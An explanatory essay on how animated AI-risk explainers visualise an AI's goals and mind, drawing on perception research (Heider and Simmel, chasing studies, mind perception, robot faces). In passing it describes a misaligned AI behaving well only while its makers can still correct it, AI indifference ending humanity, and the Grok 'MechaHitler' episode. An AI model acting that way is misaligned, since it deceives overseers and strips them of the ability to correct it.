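# How Animated Explainers Depict an AI System's Goals and Mind

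## What do animators have to invent when they show an AI?

An animated explainer is a short video, wholly or partly drawn, that teaches an idea to a general audience. Over the past decade, a handful of YouTube channels have used the form to explain artificial intelligence, particularly the worry that advanced AI systems might act against the interests of the people who build and use them.

An animator who shows an AI has to make something up, usually a body and some outward sign of a goal or a thought. Animators can look up the shape of a volcano or a virus, but the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are very large sets of numbers running in data centres. Footage of a data centre would show racks, cables and fans, but not what the system is aiming at or how it arrived at an answer.

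Relying on words alone is also hard, because the field's vocabulary means little to outsiders. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes an event in Berkeley where Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who founded the research group Palisade, advised video makers on talking to the public. He told them that ordinary people do not discuss "mesa-optimizers" (trained systems that themselves pursue a goal), and that "no one will understand you" if you do.

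### What there is to draw

A *model* is the set of numbers together with the fixed arithmetic that uses them. It takes in text and produces a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The program picks one of these words or pieces, adds it to the text and runs the arithmetic again.

*Training* sets the numbers. The computer predicts the next word of a passage that somebody has already written, checks the prediction against the real word, and shifts the numbers slightly so that the real word would have come out likelier. Repeat this over an enormous quantity of text and the model becomes good at continuing almost anything. At no point does an engineer write down the rules that the finished model follows. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that AIs are "grown rather than crafted", and likened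 the work to growing an organism. (That is already half a character design. An animator who takes the comparison literally will draw something alive.)

This stage produces a *base model*, trained only to predict text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce four more questions, as if the page were an exam paper. To get an assistant, developers train it further, often with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Training uses those predictions as a score, the *reward*, to strengthen some behaviour and weaken the rest. The character that the model then presents in its answers, typically polite and helpful, is its *persona*.

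Reward is a tool of training, and the trained system may not want it. A model that scored well for pleasing answers might have acquired a tendency to help people, to flatter them, or to do some unnamed mixture of the two, and the scores alone do not show which. A *goal*, for such a system, is an outcome that its behaviour keeps working towards even when something gets in the way. Theorists sometimes write goals as a *utility function*, a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that they can describe an agent as seeking the highest number. If a tidy room scores 10 and a messy one 3, the agent tidies. A utility function describes behaviour and does not imply that the machine contains a list of scores.

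An *agent* is a system that acts. US congressman Ted Lieu, writing about his own experiments, describes agentic AI as models that "go out into the world and act", while a chatbot only answers. He had one pitch an opinion piece to the *Los Angeles Times* from a new email account because he could not predict what it would do with access to his real one.

A system is *misaligned* when it pursues ends that its makers or users did not intend, whether or not it bears them any malice. In a video that the studio Rational Animations made with the campaign group ControlAI, the narrator says that advanced AIs would probably end humanity for the same reason humans ended so many other species, which is that humans were busy reshaping the world and keeping the others around was not worth the effort. This indifference is much harder to draw than hatred, which animators can show with a familiar facial expression.

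### Who makes the pictures

Kurzgesagt, a Munich studio that Philipp Dettmer founded in 2013, is by far the largest of the channels here, with more than 25 million subscribers to its English channel by June 2026. AI is one of many science topics it covers. According to Kurzgesagt's *Our video process*, its artists combine flat two-dimensional animation with some 3D elements. They choose visual metaphors for each scene after the script is written, and the recorded voiceover then sets the timing. The studio calls "quirky and relatable characters" its trademark and offers its mitochondria and brown dwarfs (failed stars) as examples. It was giving personalities to things that have none long before anyone used its style to depict a machine that talks.

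Animation is slow work, and the blog post *How to Make a Kurzgesagt Video (in Just 1200 Hours)* gives the studio's estimate of the labour in each video. Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt* records a contract of about $2.65 million over two years for videos on effective altruism and humanity's long-run future. The studio also openly admits that it simplifies. Kurzgesagt's *Let's create together!*, a page for prospective sponsors, promotes a video about how the channel knowingly lies "in each and every video" and why it will continue to do so.

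Rational Animations is a fully remote nonprofit studio that makes animated videos with a strong focus on AI safety, according to Emanuele Ascani, who founded it with Michela Biancini. He says it has 450,000 subscribers and 32 million views. The podcast host Liron Shapira notes that Robert Miles is its narrator. Miles also has his own channel, where he appears on camera and explains technical ideas about AI risk.

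Siliconversations, a channel whose creator goes by Liam, belongs to the same circle, and AI in Context thanks him for support and advice. There is little public information about Siliconversations' drawing style, costs or audience.

AI in Context, by contrast, is mainly filmed rather than animated. The careers charity 80,000 Hours runs the channel, and Aric Floyd, a former actor, presents it. Chana Messinger's *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025) describes rented studios, a professional crew, cinema cameras and props. The team was aiming for something like a Vox explainer and arrived at a "cinematic" style more or less by accident. The first video, about a scenario called AI 2027, had 8.9 million views by the time of the retrospective and cost about $160,000 including staff time. The second, about an episode in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself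 MechaHitler, had 2.7 million views and cost about $174,000. 80,000 Hours reported by March 2026 that the two videos had passed 10 million and 3 million views, and that the channel had contracted another editor and animator.

On a filmed channel, a presenter such as Floyd or Miles can talk to the camera when the script makes a point that has no obvious picture. Rational Animations is fully animated and has only a narrator's voice, so its animators must put something on the screen for as long as the narrator speaks.

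### Counting viewers

Most of the public figures on costs come from Marcus Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), an attempt to do for AI safety videos what charity evaluators do for malaria nets. The raw unit is the viewer-minute:

viewer-minutes = views × video length × share of the video watched

A ten-minute video with a million views has 3.3 million viewer-minutes if the average viewer watches 33% of it. Abramovitch chose 33% as the default after talking with creators, and used real data where creators sent it. He then multiplied viewer-minutes by three weights: how influential the audience is; fidelity, meaning how well an important message gets across, with the average Robert Miles video set at 1; and how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear, on a scale from −1 to 1. He divided the result by cost to get quality-adjusted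 viewer-minutes per dollar, and good channels scored roughly 150 to 300.

Abramovitch estimated that Miles had 31.6 million viewer-minutes and about $1 million in costs over ten years, or some 32 unadjusted minutes per dollar. He put a Super Bowl advertisement at about 8. The cost for Miles is a guess, extrapolated from about $300,000 in grants over three years. Rational Animations confirmed a total of $4,395,132, or around 14 cents a view using Ascani's figure of 32 million views. AI in Context's first video cost less than 2 cents a view. The comparison is skewed in favor of AI in Context, which films its videos, because it sets one very successful video against a studio's whole catalogue, but drawing everything is clearly expensive.

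The 33% default seems fine for videos like AI in Context's. According to Messinger's retrospective, viewers watched 29% of the channel's first video on average and 35% of its second, so the default would have overstated viewing time by about 14% for the first and understated it by about 6% for the second. The default looks much worse for podcasts, since one creator on the list commented that viewers watched only 12% of his most popular ones. The same creator corrected the viewing and cost figures for his short videos and got a score of 389, compared with Abramovitch's 18, which suggests that the final ranking depends heavily on its inputs.

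The weights are even less reliable. Miles got 12 for audience and Rational Animations got 4, largely because when Abramovitch asked people to name an AI safety YouTuber, nearly all of them named Miles first, and a few credited his videos with their careers. The commenter thought this was unfair to the animators, since people naturally remember Miles, who started early and is one of the few people on the list who shows his face.

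None of these numbers measures what viewers came to believe about AI. The fidelity weight is Abramovitch's own judgement of the videos, and Messinger says her team lacks good data on who is watching or whether the videos change behaviour. A large audience doesn't show that a style of drawing works either, since views can also depend on the title. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel Species, told the Berkeley event that one of his videos flopped until he changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, presumably without changing the pictures. It then reached 10 million views.

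Many of the people who pay for these pictures also have a case to make. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views across 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute, another campaigning nonprofit, has funded 30 media projects. The funders' aims don't make the pictures wrong, but they are a reason to look closely at what the pictures imply.

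### The usual inventions

Most depictions of an AI in animated explainers follow a few conventions, and a single video may use several.

| Convention | What viewers can see | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Blob | A single thing with an edge, which can move, grow and swallow other things | The many copies of a model that run at once on separate machines; any account of how it works |
| Eyes and face | Where the AI's attention is, and what mood it is in | The fact that a language model has no gaze, and that a friendly tone need not match anything inside it |
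| Cute robot | A body that does things in the world, and a character to like or pity | The fact that most current systems are software; the harm a likeable system could do |
| Tentacled mass | How foreign the model beneath the polite persona may be | The human writing that the model learned from; its ordinary usefulness |
| Meter or counter | A goal as a quantity, and progress towards it | Where the number comes from, and whether the system tracks any single number at all |
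| Spoken thoughts or network diagram | Reasoning as a series of sentences, or the model as connected parts | Whether the sentences match the computation; what the activity in the parts means |
| Stand-in, such as an alien | The relation between a cleverer party and a weaker one | Training, human data, and the company that built the system and can change it |

Every diagram omits things, so the right-hand column is not a list of mistakes. A blob that represented every copy of a model on every machine would be unwatchable. An omission becomes a problem when viewers fill the gap with something false, such as the assumption that an AI drawn with one body can be in only one place.

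Sober-looking graphics carry the same risk as monsters. The Rational Animations video with ControlAI shows AI progress as a line on a chart, running from GPT-2 in 2019 up to machines that tower over people as people tower over ants. The narrator says that a large enough model should be able to do any intellectual task a human can, and the script has the universal approximation theorem on screen. Roughly, the theorem is that a big enough neural network can match any continuous function as closely as you like. Readers of the script objected that polynomials can do the same, and that the theorem doesn't show whether a trained network will cope with cases it has not seen. The studio's head writer later agreed and called it an honest mistake that had got through several rounds of feedback on scripts and storyboards.

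### Human or alien, harmless or dangerous

How human an AI looks in a video does not determine how dangerous it appears, though people often treat a human look as always reassuring and a strange one as always threatening. *Anthropomorphism* is attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Its opposite, an *alienating depiction*, stresses how unlike a human the AI is. Someone who complains about a cute robot in a video on AI risk could mean either that it makes software look like a person or that it makes a hazard look safe.

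All four combinations of human or alien and harmless or dangerous are easy to find or imagine. A chatbot portrayed the way Kurzgesagt portrays its mitochondria would be human in manner and harmless. Rational Animations has also made a video in which superhuman AIs with misaligned personas drive humanity to extinction. It modelled them on Sydney, the persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed shortly after its release, so they are dangerous but have a recognisable personality. The shoggoth meme, in which a language model is a tentacled monster holding a smiling mask, is alien and dangerous. Soares's organism could be drawn as alien and harmless. He allowed that the misbehaviour of today's systems "can be kind of cute", which would suit a small, faceless creature blundering about in a laboratory dish, though he expects the creature to grow.

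The remedies also differ. Removing the face and voice makes an AI look less human, but the result may be a blob that is just as endearing. Red light and ominous music make a robot frightening but no less like a person. Anyone testing these designs on an audience can also confuse the two effects. If one group sees a smiling robot and another sees a tentacled monster, any difference in how afraid they are could come from the monster's strangeness, its menace, or both.

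## Why do viewers see intentions in a blob or a moving shape?

Viewers get much of their sense of intention from movement, so a moving blob can seem to have intentions even without a face, voice or limbs. This makes a blob a less safe choice than it looks for an animator who doesn't want software to resemble a person.

### Two triangles and a disc

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed undergraduate women a film about two and a half minutes long. It contained a large triangle, a small triangle, a disc, and a rectangle with a section that opened and shut like a door. The figures were cardboard cut-outs on a lit glass plate, and the experimenters moved them a short distance between exposures.

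In Heider and Simmel's film, a large triangle goes into a rectangle and closes the door. A small triangle and a disc appear, and the large triangle comes out and repeatedly hits the small one while the disc slips inside. The large triangle follows the disc in and goes after it from corner to corner. The small triangle opens the door, the disc gets out, and the pair shut the large triangle in. It eventually gets out, follows them twice around the rectangle until they leave, and hits the walls until they break. Heider and Simmel used a few "anthropomorphic" words in their own list of scenes because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow.

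One group of 34 viewers received no instruction except to write down what happened in the film. Thirty-three described the shapes as living things, nearly always people (two chose birds), and 19 told a connected story. The remaining viewer described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, but even she called the large triangle "he" by the end.

Heider and Simmel told a group of 36 viewers to interpret the movements as the actions of persons, then asked them questions such as "What kind of a person is the big triangle?" Thirty-five called it aggressive, bad-tempered, a bully or something similar. Half explained the fight as two men fighting over a woman, and 11 attributed it to the big triangle's personality. Thirty-three said the disc went into the house for safety, and 34 said the big triangle broke the house because it was angry and thwarted. Because these viewers had been told to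 see persons, their answers are evidence of how closely they agreed about motives. The evidence that people see characters without a hint comes from the group of 34 viewers who were not told to do so.

The remaining 44 got the same instruction but saw the film backwards. All but two again described human actions, though their stories varied far more. One story was about a prisoner and his executioner, and another was about a married couple arguing over a child.

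This is a lot to conclude from one short film. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* describes a later attempt to reproduce the result with 32 new videos and notes that many researchers have kept using the original film. Other experiments have tested components of the movements separately.

### Which movements do it

The most basic cue is that a shape starts moving without a push. According to the review *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)*, starting from rest, changing speed or direction, and moving upwards all need an internal source of energy. Adults see a shape moving up as more alive than one moving down.

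Heider and Simmel's film shows how much it matters whether a shape moves by itself. When the large triangle and the door move together, nothing at the point of contact shows which is pushing the other, yet every viewer saw the triangle move the door. Heider and Simmel attributed this to the rest of the film, in which the door never moves alone and the triangles and disc constantly do. They expected that if the door had also moved around by itself, it would have seemed to push the triangle, but they didn't make a film to test this.

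Researchers have studied steering towards a target more closely than any other cue. The psychologists Gao, Scholl and colleagues showed viewers several discs drifting at random. In some trials one disc, the "wolf", pursued another, the "sheep", and viewers had to say whether there was a wolf and which disc it was. They were most accurate by far when the wolf always headed straight for the sheep. Their accuracy fell as the experimenters added random movement or let the wolf's heading stray.

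Ji, Ward and Green (2023) extended the task in *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality*. In one version, a decoy disc chased the mirror image of the sheep's path, so its movement correlated with the sheep's as closely as the real wolf's did. Viewers almost never chose the decoy. In another version, the wolf moved exactly as before but the sheep was invisible, and viewers could not find the wolf. The appearance of pursuit therefore depends on seeing both the pursuer and its target.

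A shape also seems to have intentions when it reacts to another object before they touch. Inside the house, the large triangle rushes at the disc, and the disc jumps to another corner before the triangle arrives. Of the 36 viewers who answered questions about this scene, 33 described the disc as escaping, avoiding the triangle, fearing it or something similar. A billiard ball moves after it is hit, so a shape that moves before contact seems to have noticed the other object.

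Going round an obstacle suggests something stronger, an aim rather than a simple pull. A paper clip drawn towards a magnet stops at a wall, but when the disc is shut inside the house, Heider and Simmel's small triangle travels along the outside to the door and opens it. The argument for this cue is good, but Heider and Simmel did not test detours separately, so their experiment did not measure its effect.

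Pointing a shape at a target seems to have a more limited effect. Kawabe (2025), in *Implied object direction from eye location enhances animacy ratings*, placed eyes on moving objects to imply which way they faced. The eyes made the objects look more alive but did not help viewers detect a chase.

A shape can also look alive because its outline changes. Beginner animators traditionally practise by giving emotions to a flour sack, which has no limbs or face and can only squash, stretch and twist. Kawabe (2017), in *Perceiving Animacy From Deformation and Translation*, tested a similar effect with a plain grey rectangle. He took recordings of jumping people, displayed as points of light, and copied the vertical movement of the highest and lowest points onto the rectangle's top and bottom edges. Ten observers rated the rectangle about as alive as the points of light, and gave lower ratings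 when it only stretched or only travelled. With so few observers, the similar ratings are weak evidence that the rectangle and the jumpers looked equally alive. The advantage of combining stretching and travelling is better supported, because it appeared again in ten new observers who had never seen the jumpers.

Parovel (2023), in *Perceiving animacy from kinematics*, calls the impression of animacy fast, automatic and irresistible, and an influential review by Scholl and Tremoulet (2000) takes the same view. But in the experiments in *Linking perceptual animacy to attention*, each extra object on the screen slowed the search for a chase twice as much as it slowed the search for objects of matching colour, so chases do not immediately stand out in a crowded display. Both findings could be right if the impression is hard to resist once a viewer is looking at the right shapes. When an animator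 puts one blob in the middle of an empty frame, the viewer does not need to search for it.

### What sort of mind?

*Mind perception* is how much mind people attribute to a thing, regardless of how much it has. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, studied it with 2,399 completed online surveys. In each survey, people compared 13 characters in pairs on a single capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans, or on a single personal judgement. The characters included a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a robot.

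The researchers then ran a factor analysis, which groups ratings that rise and fall together into a smaller number of underlying dimensions. Two dimensions accounted for nearly all the variation among the 18 capacities. *Experience*, the capacity to feel, covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven others. *Agency*, the capacity to plan and act, covered self-control, morality, memory, planning and three others. The Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007) reports that people rated the baby high in experience and low in agency, and God the other way round.

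In Gray and colleagues' 2007 study, the robot scored below adult humans on both agency and experience. Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020) note in *I saw it on YouTube!* that the gap was wider for experience. People more readily attributed plans to the robot than feelings. Respondents were rating one particular robot, Kismet, from a photograph and a description of a "sociable" machine that communicates through gaze, facial expression, posture and babble. They did not see it move, and none of them had used a chatbot that could write an essay.

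Agency and experience are linked to different moral reactions. Across the 13 characters, the sense that a character would deserve punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and only 0.22 with experience. Reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience. An explainer about misaligned AI therefore mainly needs to show agency, which in the survey included "making plans and working toward" a goal, and can leave out hunger and rage.

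Viewers tend to attribute both goals and feelings to moving shapes. Heider and Simmel's viewers said the large triangle was trying to catch the disc, and they also described it as bad-tempered. Eight of the 36 who answered questions described the small triangle and the disc as elated or happy when the large triangle was shut in, based on the two shapes circling and touching each other.

The added feelings may change how a machine comes across. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) gave 45 people written descriptions of a supercomputer, without a picture of a body or face. On a five-point scale of unease, a computer that was merely very powerful averaged 1.22. One that could plan ahead and act independently averaged 1.36, a negligible difference, and one that could feel hunger, fear and other emotions averaged 3.27. Feeling uneasy about a computer is different from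 judging it dangerous, and a computer that could plan was a less unsettling idea in 2012 than it is now. Still, the ability to plan and act independently, which is the main concern in AI risk videos, barely bothered these readers. An animator who wants a reaction therefore has a reason to give the machine feelings, even if the script gives it none.

### When people are more likely to do it

People do not treat every moving object as a person. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed that three things make anthropomorphism more likely:

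- Knowledge about humans comes easily to mind and seems to fit the object. The later framework paper *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* lists a human shape, a voice and gestures among the triggers.
- The person wants to understand and predict what the object will do, particularly when its behaviour is uncertain and matters to them.
- The person lacks social contact and would like some.

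A faceless blob gives viewers little of the first factor unless the narrator says it "wants" something. The second probably makes viewers much more likely to see intentions in the blob. Viewers of a video about AI risk hear that a powerful system may behave in ways its makers cannot foresee, and then see a shape whose next move they have to guess. If the theory is right, the subject alone makes people readier to see a character. The third factor depends on who is watching, and an animator can't do much about it.

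### The blob

Suppose an animator depicts an AI as a plain dark blob that has no eyes and makes no sound. The blob grows, absorbs small objects and flows around a barrier.

Growth alone is a fairly weak cue that something is alive, since bread dough and puddles also grow. Kawabe's rectangle looked most alive when it stretched as it travelled, so a blob that bulges in one direction and then slides that way should seem more alive than one that swells evenly in place, though this is an extrapolation from a jumping rectangle. The intention the blob suggests is vague, something like a wish to spread.

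Absorbing objects is more specific, and who seems responsible depends on how the blob and the objects move. If the blob crosses the screen to objects that have been lying still, viewers get two cues, self-starting movement and steering towards a target, and will probably see eating or seizing. If the blob keeps still while the objects drift into it, the objects appear to move themselves, and the blob could pass for a hole. If the objects back away before the blob touches them, viewers see a hunt and attribute fear to the objects as well.

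Flowing round a barrier is the most persuasive of the three, provided that something lies on the other side. The blob looks determined because it bends its path, clears the barrier and turns back towards the same object, which water flowing round a rock does not do. The viewer sees an aim that has survived an interruption. Without the object, much of this impression should disappear, just as Ji and colleagues' viewers could no longer pick out the wolf when they could not see the sheep.

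Eyes, faces and bodies can make a shape seem to have intentions, but viewers also see intentions without them. Heider and Simmel's figures had none of these features and still came across as a bully, a hero and a frightened girl. An animator who deletes a blob's eyes but keeps its path therefore removes only one source of apparent intention.

The path a shape takes can also misrepresent the argument about AI. The Rational Animations video with ControlAI, for instance, attributes human extinction to an AI's indifference. A blob that turns towards people and speeds up as they run looks like a predator, which suggests nearly the opposite. A blob that spreads at a steady rate over people, roads and trees without changing course would fit the script better, though it would probably be duller to watch.

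### Does it look like pursuit because it is?

When a viewer sees a blob as hunting, that impression reflects how the animator moved it. Heider and Simmel's large triangle was a piece of cardboard with no desires, yet 35 of 36 people found it belligerent. Similarly, a vivid impression that a cartoon AI is pursuing something is no evidence that any real system has a goal.

The impression of intention is sometimes correct. An animal or machine that is really pursuing something often starts moving by itself, turns when its target turns and goes around obstacles, so these cues are probably useful in ordinary life. But they are unreliable even when the movement on screen records a real event, as an experiment by Ji and colleagues shows.

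The researchers filmed two kinds of "wolf", each a disc chasing a sheep. One was steered by a person with a keyboard, who was trying to catch a sheep steered by another person. The other was steered by a simple program that always moved in whichever of eight permitted directions pointed most nearly at the sheep. Eighty-one viewers watched 72 clips and tried to pick the wolf out of 20 identical numbered discs. They found both kinds more often than chance, but they were much better at spotting the program's wolf. The difference was 1.35 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. The human wolves looked less like hunters, even though they had a real goal and very few failed to catch the sheep in the end.

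The program's rule also includes nothing about obstacles. If a wall stood between the program and the sheep, the program would push against the wall, like the paper clip, for as long as the sheep stayed where it was.

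## What do glowing eyes, faces and cute robot bodies suggest?

Many cartoon machines have a face, and two stock characters are especially familiar. One is the menacing machine with a lit eye, which owes much of its fame to HAL 9000, the ship's computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and to the killer robot of *The Terminator* (1984). The other is a harmless robot with a small, round body and big eyes.

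Explainers use similar characters even when the subject has no body. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a Rational Animations script published by Writer, calls an early language model "a horny robot" and part of the training software a "Dark Coach of Pure Evil". The wording alone presents two pieces of software as a comic robot and a villain, before any animation is added.

### What an eye tells the viewer

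Glowing eyes are a handy way to show that a machine is on, looking at something or talking, particularly if it has no mouth. They need not suggest a threat. The fan-written wiki TV Tropes gives examples from Gundam, a Japanese franchise about giant war machines, whose eyes start to glow when they power up or scan a target. In the Brave series, robots with faceplates flash their eyes to show they are speaking.

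According to *Enhancing emotional expression in cat-like robots*, eye contact with a person or a robot triggers bodily responses linked to affection and attention. A camera-like eye that turns towards viewers is therefore likely to make the machine seem interested in them, even if the script describes a program that only receives text.

People usually read a red eye as angry. *EmoACT* (2025), which describes software for the humanoid robot Pepper, assigns red eyes to anger, green to happiness, dark blue to sadness and black to fear. The designers took these pairings from earlier research on colour, but that research is less consistent. *The Power of Color* (2018) cites work that links red tones with happiness as well as anger, and blue with both calm and sadness. It adds that context probably matters, since a red light on a television means something different from one on a car's dashboard.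 *The association between emotional arousal and color lightness of facial digital expressions* points out that most studies of hue and emotion changed brightness and saturation at the same time, so some of the anger that people associate with red may come from a stronger light.

In a video about AI risk, a red eye will presumably look hostile, partly because of its colour and partly because the narrator is worried and the audience has probably heard of HAL.

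An eye also reveals little about mood without the rest of the face. In an experiment reported in *Perception of Emotions in Human and Robot Faces* (2024), 305 people watched videos of human and robot faces and named the emotions. They were less accurate when they could see only the region around the eyes. The robot eyes in *Anthropomorphic Robotic Eyes* had movable eyebrows, and people recognised anger and sadness well, surprise about half the time, and happiness, fear and disgust poorly. The paper attributes the success with anger and sadness to the extreme positions of the eyebrows. A single glowing lens has no eyebrows, so viewers have to get the machine's mood from the colour, the music and the story.

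A sudden change from blue to red is more specific than either colour alone, because it marks a moment. Viewers will probably conclude that something inside the machine has just changed from good to bad. This fits poorly with a common worry about misaligned AI, that a system might behave well while its makers can still correct it and stop behaving well once they can't. In that case, the system's goal stays the same and only its opportunities change. The red eyes also provide a visible warning, which developers want but don't have.

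### The baby-faced robot

Cute robots get much of their appeal from the proportions of human infants. *Designing Animated Characters for Children of Different Ages*, a Disney Research paper, lists the main ways babies differ from adults: a large head for the body, large round eyes for the face, features set low on the face, and a short, wide nose with a sunken bridge. Even three-year-olds can use such cues to tell a baby from a child or an adult. Animators often exaggerate these features, and can do so as easily on a machine as on a person.

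Robot makers have been moving in the same direction. In *Characterizing the Design Space of Rendered Robot Faces*, Kalegina, Schroeder and colleagues surveyed 157 robot faces displayed on screens. These faces are cheaper and more flexible than mechanical ones. Weymouth's *Good Robot, Bad Robot* bases its advice for designing social robots on "appeal", a traditional principle of character animation.

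The proportions suggest a personality as well as an age. People with baby faces tend to seem kinder, warmer, more honest, more naive and physically weaker than people with mature faces. These impressions can affect how others judge a harmful act. *Impact of Litigants' Baby-facedness and Attractiveness on Adjudications in Small Claims Courts* (Zebrowitz and McDonald, 1991) examined 506 real cases. Defendants with more babyish faces were more likely to win when accused of doing something on purpose. In negligence cases they were somewhat more likely to lose, but that difference was not statistically significant.

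A baby face seems to suggest someone who might blunder but would not scheme. If viewers judge cartoon robots the same way, a cute robot that floods a house will look clumsy. But this evidence comes from human defendants in small claims courts, so it may not apply to cartoons. The defendants' faces also weren't randomly assigned, so other differences between them could explain the results.

### Hitting a robot with a hockey stick

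In 2015 the robotics company Boston Dynamics released videos in which people kicked its dog-like robot Spot and hit its humanoid robot Atlas with a hockey stick to show how well the machines kept their balance. Many viewers were upset. The animal rights group PETA said it would not lose sleep over the incident, but most reasonable people find "even the idea of such violence inappropriate".

Küster and colleagues used online videos like these to study how people see robots' minds. Each of the 160 participants watched one of five YouTube videos, chosen at random and lasting between 46 seconds and 2 minutes 41 seconds. Two videos showed what Spot and Atlas could do, including Spot opening a door. Another two showed a person hurting the same robots while the robots tried to do something. The fifth showed a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, as a more familiar comparison. Only about 32 participants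 watched each video.

Atlas did not seem to have more of a mind than Spot, and the abuse did not increase mind perception. The researchers had expected the first effect because Atlas looks more human. They had expected the second because earlier experiments found that people attribute more mind to a robot, or even a corpse, when someone deliberately harms it, perhaps because wrongdoing seems to require a victim who can suffer.

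| What viewers rated | Spot | Atlas | Roomba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, the capacity to plan and act (1–7) | 3.76 | 3.09 | not compared |
| Experience, the capacity to feel (1–7) | 2.06 | 1.57 | not compared |
| Consciousness (1–7) | 3.45 | 2.72 | not compared |
| Capacity for pain (1–7) | 1.75 | 1.50 | not compared |
| Discomfort with robots in general (1–9) | 4.64 | 4.22 | 3.13 |
| Hopes for AI (1–7) | 5.49 | 5.31 | 4.85 |

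Spot scored higher than Atlas on agency, experience and consciousness, while the difference for pain could easily be due to chance. All of these scores were below the midpoint of the scale, so viewers didn't see much of a mind in either robot. Spot seemed most conscious to them in the video where it opened a door and nobody hurt it. Küster and colleagues concluded that a surprisingly human ability may suggest a mind more strongly than a human appearance does.

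However, viewers thought Atlas deserved more compassion and protection when a person was hurting it than when nobody was, and more than Spot did under similar treatment. For Spot, the abuse made no reliable difference. Viewers also judged hurting Atlas to be more wrong than hurting Spot, with average ratings of 3.13 for Atlas and 3.91 for Spot on a scale from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right). That gap narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers took viewers' gender into account. A human shape may therefore attract sympathy for a robot even when people see less of a mind in it.

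It is plausible that ability matters more than looks, but the experiment did not separate the two, because nobody saw Atlas open the same door or a dog-like robot do something dull. Küster and colleagues also suggested that Spot may have scored high because it looks like a dog, and people already think of dogs as emotional and attached to their owners.

The effect on attitudes was also mixed. Spot and Atlas both made people more uncomfortable with robots than the Roomba did. Average discomfort was higher for Spot, although the researchers had expected the humanoid Atlas to cause the most. Yet people who saw Spot or Atlas were also more hopeful about AI than Roomba viewers, and the groups' overall concern about AI did not differ reliably. When the researchers combined all the Boston Dynamics videos and looked at individual statements, those viewers agreed more strongly that AI would displace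 jobs. They also tended to be more concerned about losing control of AI and about its use in war, but both results fell just short of statistical significance. With nine statements to compare, one or two of these differences could be due to chance.

Discomfort with a robot is a poor guide to what somebody thinks of AI. People who comment that a video's robot is creepy haven't necessarily become more worried about the technology, and may even have become more excited about it.

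### A financial adviser called David

A friendly machine could also affect how much risk people see. Reani, He and Bao (2026) tested this in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* with 1,256 people who asked a simulated chatbot for financial advice. The participants did not watch a video, and "risk" meant the risk of following the chatbot's investment recommendation, not the risk of AI harming society.

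The researchers randomly varied the adviser's name ("bot#156" or "David"), its picture (a computer or a photograph of a person) and its writing style (machine-like or warm and conversational). On a seven-point scale of how human the adviser seemed, the warm style added 0.29 points and the photograph added 0.20. The name made almost no difference.

The main result was that seeing the adviser as human lowered perceived risk by raising trust. This result came from comparing people who saw the adviser as more human with people who saw it as less human, whichever version they had used. It is therefore weaker evidence against friendly robots than a difference between the randomly assigned designs would have been. Those designs had no detectable direct effect on trust.

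Reani and colleagues estimated the following links, after adjusting for age, gender, education and income:

- Each extra point of perceived humanness went with 0.218 more points of *cognitive trust*, meaning confidence in the adviser's competence.
- Each extra point of cognitive trust went with 0.320 fewer points of perceived risk.
- Among people with equal cognitive trust, each extra point of perceived humanness went with 0.154 more points of perceived risk.

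The route through trust is the product of the first two numbers, 0.218 × −0.320, or about −0.070. Adding the remaining link gives the overall relationship:

0.154 − 0.070 = 0.084

Overall, people who found the adviser more human thought its recommendation was slightly riskier, because some other factor raised perceived risk more than trust lowered it. Feeling that the adviser was warm and caring, which the researchers measured separately, did not make the recommendation seem safer either.

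Perceived humanness was linked to lower risk through trust, and this link was stronger among people who rated their knowledge of finance as low (−0.093 per point of humanness) than among those who rated it as high (−0.060). The direct link to higher risk was indistinguishable from zero in the low-knowledge group and 0.161 in the high-knowledge group. A human manner may therefore reassure novices a little while making knowledgeable people more wary. Alternatively, people who already like chatbots may find them both more human and more trustworthy, in which case changing the design would do very little.

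Most people who watch an introduction to AI risk are presumably novices, so the effect through trust is the one to worry about. But the effects were small, and all the factors the researchers measured together explained only about 7% of the differences in perceived risk.

### Almost human

A face can also put people off by being too realistic. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like more humanlike robots better, until a robot looks almost but not quite like a person. Liking then drops sharply, and recovers only when the robot is nearly indistinguishable from a person. Mori called this dip the *uncanny valley*.

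Evidence for the uncanny valley is mixed, and researchers disagree about its cause. One well-supported explanation is a mismatch between features, such as artificial eyes in an otherwise human face. A machine can also be frightening without being uncanny in Mori's sense, for example because it looks like a corpse or threatens someone.

Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025), in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, reviewed 53 studies to find out whether the uncanny valley reduces trust. Of the 41 that tested the link, 17 reported a direct effect, 24 reported an effect that was indirect or depended on factors such as the setting or the viewer's age, and 10 reported no effect, with ten studies counted in two of these groups. Another seven studies failed to produce the uncanny effect. The reviewers took each study's conclusions at face value, so these counts probably make the evidence look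 firmer than it is.

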